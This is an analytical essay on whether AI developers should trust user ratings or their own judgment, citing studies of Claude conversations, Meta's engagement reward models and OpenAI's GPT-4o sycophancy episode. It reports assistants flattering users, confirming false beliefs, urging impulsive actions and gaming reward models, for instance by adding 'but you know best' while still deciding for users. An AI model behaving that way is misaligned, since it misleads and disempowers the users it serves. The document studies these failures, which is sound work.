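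The architects were also more willing to impose the safe option than the lottery. When architect and chooser both preferred the €15, the architect imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed it in only 52.2%. Grossmann suggests that people find it easier to impose an option that nobody can regret. Similarly, a developer might train an AI assistant to tell users to see a professional even when neither the developer nor the users think that is the best answer.

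An architect can sometimes get the outcome she wants by leaving a chooser's mistake uncorrected. If the shop's developer thinks that 4K is good enough, the shopper's false belief leads her to buy the set the developer would have picked, so the developer has a reason not to correct her. Grossmann gave architects the chance to tell a chooser the odds, and a minority declined. Those who declined tended to think that the chooser's mistakes would lead him towards the option they preferred, and they were also more likely to intervene. Only about 3.3% of participants appeared to withhold information strategically, but none of them could earn anything by it, unlike a shop that makes more money on 4K sets.

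These results are a reason to prefer briefed ratings, where the user still gives the verdict, to predicted ones. The developer's tastes can distort a predicted rating, both when the developer estimates what the user would say and when it decides how far to follow that estimate. If the developer has to use predictions, it could at least brief a sample of users and check how often their verdicts match the predictions.

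### Automated judges and users' corrections

The language models that developers often use to judge answers can also miss what a user knows, even if using them might seem to avoid the problem of people projecting their own ideals. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers to 500 difficult questions and planted four kinds of error in them, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One error removed the condition from a database command that should delete only inactive users, so that it deleted every user. Another model then tried to improve each answer, either with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error or with none.

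Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly strong model, fixed 86.3% of the errors by itself and 95.6% with feedback. The researchers also tested feedback on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. It raised the share of complaints that the model dealt with from 70% to 89%, and from 26% to 53% for a much smaller model.

A stronger model then compared the two improved versions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, so a good judge should always have preferred it. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, the judge preferred the correct one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real errors. It did better with the smaller model's versions, at 80.9% and 54%. Some of its failures were ties, which it was allowed to declare.

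It could spot the errors in an easier test, picking the original answer at least 96.6% of the time when the alternative was a copy that differed only in the planted error. It did worse with rewritten answers, which also differed in style and organisation, and the researchers found that it gave too much weight to stylistic changes. Models were also worse at judging corrections to errors that they couldn't fix unaided. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 87.7% of the smaller model's corrections on questions where it hadn't needed feedback itself, and 72.2% on questions where it had.

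So a developer that replaces users' complaints with an automated judge may lose corrections that only users could supply. But the results from real conversations are less reliable than those with planted errors. The researchers counted a complaint as resolved if the new answer addressed it, so a model giving in to a mistaken user could count as a correction, even though the judge would have been right to prefer the other answer. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automated decisions about which real complaints had been resolved (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The researchers did not have anyone check the comparisons between versions, because people found the long answers too hard to compare.

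The study can also help developers decide what kind of feedback to collect. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with less informative feedback, and the table shows the share of planted errors each model fixed.

| What the feedback told the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
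| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model only that there was a problem, the closest of these to a thumbs down, produced about a third as much improvement as full instructions. A real thumbs down is even vaguer, since the user may just dislike the tone. A developer that wants to learn from users should therefore let them explain their ratings in writing.

But written feedback helps only if the user has noticed the problem. The simulated users always knew what was wrong with the answer, whereas the shopper believed her television was 8K and so would have written positive feedback.

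The researchers also left out complaints that reflected one user's tastes, such as that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This removed more than half of the complaints found in real conversations. A developer that wants an assistant to suit each user can't leave these out, and it would have little chance of guessing that a user is vegan without asking her.

### How people respond to assistants that overstep

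People being helped also seem to prefer help that leaves them in charge. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of how 305 people reacted to AI assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

They resisted these fully autonomous actions but didn't always see them as reducing their autonomy. A developer therefore can't assume that users will recognise when an assistant has taken a decision away from them, or complain about it in those terms. Changes made through training are even harder to notice. If a developer discounts the ratings of writers who like praise, those writers will see a less flattering assistant but may never learn why it changed.

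People can also accept soft paternalism in general but object to some kinds of correction. Ambuehl and colleagues use the term for any influence that leaves a person's options open. This is broader than Feinberg's sense and would include talking the shopper into a 4K set. People who welcome a warning about the resolution might well object to such persuasion.

People may also mind being overruled even when the result is good for them. Ambuehl and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people were willing to pay for autonomy, which is some evidence that overruling has a downside the formal models of it leave out.

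### How far developers resemble choice architects

The architects in Cologne decided about small sums for one stranger and never learned what happened to him. A developer can read whole conversations, test an assistant on many users and change its rules if people complain, and colleagues can challenge a rule before it takes effect. These advantages should help, but the architects' bias persisted even when they had accurate information about other people's choices, so more data may not be enough.

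In other ways the developer is in a worse position than the architects, who had nothing to gain from their decisions and each decided for one person. A developer may profit from the option it prefers, and it sets rules for everybody who uses the assistant.

Choosers ranked their plans without knowing which ones the architect had removed. AI users likewise don't know which answers training has made unlikely, so they can't object to losing a particular one.

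People with experience in advising others may still project their own ideals onto them. Ambuehl and colleagues mention research on professional advisers, who tend to steer clients towards the options the advisers choose for themselves. These advisers may be projecting their ideals, or they may be recommending what they sincerely believe is best. The researchers hope that later experiments will study doctors and policymakers.

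These experiments didn't compare developers' or paid annotators' predictions with what users said, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who train assistants. In a more direct test, researchers would take answers that users had already rated and ask developers and annotators to predict how each user would rate them after learning the relevant facts. The researchers would then tell the users those facts and ask them to rate the answers again. If the users' original ratings were closer to their informed ratings than the developers' predictions were, the developers would do better to follow the original ratings, even knowing that many of them were wrong.

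## Ratings and user reactions in deployed assistants

Developers have large collections of real ratings, and some have published their findings. These records don't show what users would have said if they had known the facts. But unlike the participants in the shopping experiments, these users brought their own problems and lived with the results.

### Which conversations with Claude people rated highly

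Sharma and colleagues studied how users rate conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They analyzed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

A language model graded each conversation for these risks on a scale from none to severe and checked the text for signs that the harm had happened. The researchers then compared the share of thumbs up in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

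| What Claude might distort | Example | Thumbs up where the risk was at least moderate | Thumbs up where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's relatives are spying on him | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | A user lets Claude decide whether her partner is "toxic" | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | A user sends her ex-partner a message that Claude wrote for her | Above average | Well below average |

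These conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. About 0.048% showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a distorted action. At Sharma and colleagues' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer that looks only at an overall approval rate could therefore miss the problem.

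In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude most often agreed with what the user already suspected and seldom made things up. Users asked questions such as "am I crazy?", Claude emphatically reassured them, and they made further claims based on its answers. Some then ended relationships, sent angry messages or prepared public announcements. Most of these users continued to believe what Claude had confirmed and expressed no regret.

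People who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

### What each side can take from the pattern

Critics of ratings can point to the users who adopted false beliefs. Someone who wanted to know whether his relatives were spying on him, and wrongly concluded that they were, has only believed fulfilment of his desire to know. He is still more likely than the average user to click thumbs up. A hindsight rating may not help either, because he treats every odd event as more proof that they are spying.

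Defenders of user sovereignty can point to the users who regretted their messages. These users realized on their own that the words weren't theirs, which an outsider could hardly have told from the text, and their ratings reflected it. If a developer had decided that Claude shouldn't write personal messages, it would also have overruled the users who wanted such a message, sent it and were happy with the result.

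Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its value judgments for a user's risks disempowering the user even if the intent is good, so they don't side with designer paternalism. They also accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. A user who wants to be told what to do gets what she asked for when Claude tells her, so the critics' best evidence here is the results about beliefs.

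The contrast between the groups also partly reflects how the researchers detected harm. They often identified distorted judgments and actions by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to click thumbs down. The signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude", and people who say this tend to click thumbs up. A user who sent a message that didn't reflect her values, but never noticed, would not appear in the regretful group. The study therefore shows that some people can be badly misled and delighted with the assistant at the same time, but not that people usually notice when an assistant has distorted their actions.

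### Limits of the Claude study

Each rating applies to a whole conversation. If Claude spends an hour improving a user's CV and then agrees that her former boss is a narcissist, her thumbs up may be for the help with her CV.

The researchers also could not know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Some users who liked being agreed with might have liked an honest answer even more. People who discuss their private lives might also give higher ratings than people whose code won't run, whatever Claude says to them. This explanation is less likely because the pattern held across subject areas, but people within one area can differ too.

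Few users rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused it. One possible explanation is that users have fewer technical failures to complain about with better models, so personal conversations make up a larger share of what they rate. If so, a developer that trains on ratings will rely increasingly on personal conversations, where ratings are least trustworthy.

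Finally, a language model did the grading. It came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts as risky. The grader also had only the transcript. Possible distortion most often concerned what other people think and feel, as when Claude tells a woman that her husband is manipulating her. The transcript can show that Claude had too little evidence to say this, but not whether the husband is manipulative. Many of these conversations therefore show unjustified confidence, and some of the users may have been right.

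### A preference model trained on more than clicks

Developers seldom train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which a user asks Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer, such as one that simply tells the user what to do. For each of these they generated 32 answers and used the preference model to select the top-rated one from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among those selected would rise with sample size if the model favoured them and fall if it disfavoured them.

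The share of disempowering answers barely changed. The preference model did not favor them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, so the rest of its training may have offset some of the bias. But it did not steer the assistant away from them either. A developer that wanted fewer such answers would have to add training that specifically discouraged them.

The result comes from invented conversations that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and they found their grader unreliable. It sometimes graded two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". If a developer used that grader to train an assistant, the assistant might learn to add the phrase and keep making users' decisions for them.

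### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on clicks

Meta's experience with AI characters suggests that even a company that mainly wants people to keep chatting may do badly by maximising thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by how many people used the characters and how much.

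The team trained small models to predict how a user would react to an answer. The reactions included a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a heart, written feedback and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs up and for continuing the chat largely agreed with Meta's main reward model, which it had trained on the choices of paid annotators. They therefore looked like a cheap extra source of reward. But Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because an assistant could exploit four biases in them:

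- Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed. The predictor learned to favour long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor learned to reward flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy.
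- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between, say, romantic role play and image requests. A predictor could score well by recognising the type of chat, without judging the answer.
- The predictor gave too much weight to how pleased the user had already seemed earlier in the conversation.

As with the polite shoppers in Kongsilp's experiment, a model misinterpreted the reactions. Even a developer that accepts users' verdicts as final must work out what each verdict was about before deferring to it.

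The bias against questions is a particular problem for people who want assistants to help users reason for themselves. Simulated users in experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues gave higher ratings to answers that included questions, but Meta's real users apparently waited for the answer. Nie and colleagues describe these biases but don't measure how much each one mattered.

Meta's twelfth version showed the risk of relying too heavily on any reward model. A reward model trained on traffic from real users scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, while another trained on internal traffic scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested the version on the public, about as many people engaged as before, but the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. The team now treats a very high score as a warning and aims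 for a win rate of about 60%, and no more than 65%.

Meta still uses predictions of thumbs up and continued chats to help rank several possible answers, and then trains the character on the best ones. This optimizes for the predictions less strongly than letting an algorithm search for whatever scores highest. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, however, trained the company's assistant directly on heart reactions, at a low weight, and it said goodbye more often.

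Meta relied mainly on its annotators because it could control the quality of their judgments, but those weren't very consistent either. A reward model trained on one set of comparisons agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time when all three annotators had agreed. Since the annotators were choosing the more engaging answer, their choices are no better evidence that users were well served. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, so the method works for Meta's purpose.

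### The flattering update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of ratings misleading a developer. OpenAI's posts describe how the update was trained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision to release the update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

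The first sign of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a flood of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Most of the people who wrote would presumably have clicked thumbs up if asked for a rating.

OpenAI was then preparing an update and had narrowed many candidates down to a few that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. It tried these on a share of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

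OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on April 25. OpenAI later wrote that the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

Many users soon complained publicly that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

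The two accounts differ on what the staff had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

The accounts of the cause differ slightly too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its post, OpenAI blames the combined changes, which it believes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

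### Whose judgment failed in April

The users who tried HH seem to have reported their reactions accurately, since they liked it and came back. OpenAI mistakenly treated those reactions as evidence that the update was good for users in general. It acknowledged the mistake, calling the release "the wrong call" and writing that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

The experts' judgment was better than the metrics in this case, which supports developers who want to rely on their own judgment. But OpenAI employed those experts and overruled them. One of the measures it preferred was how often people came back, which was also a commercial goal. OpenAI deferred to its users on the one occasion when deferring was also likely to increase use, so the incentive argument applies as much to its deference as it would to paternalism.

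Users also exposed the error within two days. Their complaints were much more informative than a thumbs down because they gave examples and explained what was wrong. However, the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody knows whether most users agreed with them. Even if a majority would have kept HH, OpenAI would still have had reasons to withdraw it, since it didn't want to offer an assistant that was, in the words of *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, "overly supportive but disingenuous".

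The public complained only about the most obvious flattery. OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, although Altman said that the last couple of updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis. But someone who believes that an assistant has revealed a hidden truth to him is unlikely to complain that it flatters him, so a developer that waits for complaints will miss many of the people it most needs to hear from.

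OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, to test specifically for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even if users in trials liked the model. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. So it planned to rely more on its own judgment in deciding which models to release, and to give users more choice over how a model behaved after release.

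### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less flattering and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A team of Stanford psychiatrists, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

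Many users were upset. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Within days Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and restored the old model for paying customers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

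OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's manner. It added that it had since learned more about how people used the model day to day. As the knowledge argument predicts, OpenAI apparently didn't know how much some people relied on GPT-4o until it took the model away, even though it had the conversation data and the safety research.

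A protest of this kind is better evidence of what users want than a rating, because the protesters had used both models and could explain why they wanted the old one back. A novelist who says that GPT-4o gives her better ideas is probably a good judge of that. But the protest doesn't show that the model was good for all of them. One user wrote that other models only said "I love you", while GPT-4o made the user feel it, and added, "He understood." The user certainly felt understood, but the belief that GPT-4o understood may well have been false.

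The restoration of GPT-4o was close to the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, except that here the flattering model was the option and the more challenging one was the default. It let people who knew the difference choose GPT-4o without giving it to everyone. But they didn't have to know about the risks, and only paying users had the choice.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and that customers could have a friendlier ChatGPT again. Respect for users' wishes and a desire to keep them as customers would both have led to this decision,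 so we can't infer from it which one motivated the company.

### The second retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page. The company said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates this could be about 100,000 people.

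The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of how many people wanted the model. Only paying customers had been able to choose it since August, so if OpenAI counted all its users, most of them couldn't have picked it. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to the people who used it. A small number of people can lose a great deal, but a thumbs up or a daily count gives the same weight to someone with a mild preference as to someone who has built a routine around the model.

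Those people protested again. While Altman was on a live podcast in February, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot can help isolated people practise social skills, and that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

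This time OpenAI didn't give in. It pointed out that it had used the earlier feedback when designing its newer models, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. Protesters replied that the newer models still weren't the same as GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with it.

It is harder to say whose judgment failed here than in April. In August 2025, OpenAI clearly misjudged how its users would react, and it corrected the mistake within days of their protests. Whether it was right to retire the model in the end depends on how the people who lost it have fared, which neither their protests nor OpenAI's usage figures can show. The company's stated reason was also about where to spend its effort, and dropping a product for that reason isn't paternalistic. But if OpenAI mainly wanted to end attachments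 it considered unhealthy, it was overruling adults who had already told it twice what they wanted, and it owed them that explanation.

### Developers' written rules

Both companies now have written rules against treating user approval as the final goal and against paternalism. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, as the company noted when it withdrew the April update. Under the same document, models should respect users' autonomy in legal choices that put only themselves at risk, but may express concern. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement, and should consider their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and the constitution treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. The constitution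 applies an informed-user standard to dependence, under which relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If OpenAI applied a rule like that to the people who wanted GPT-4o back, it would have to decide whether their protests already counted as reflection.
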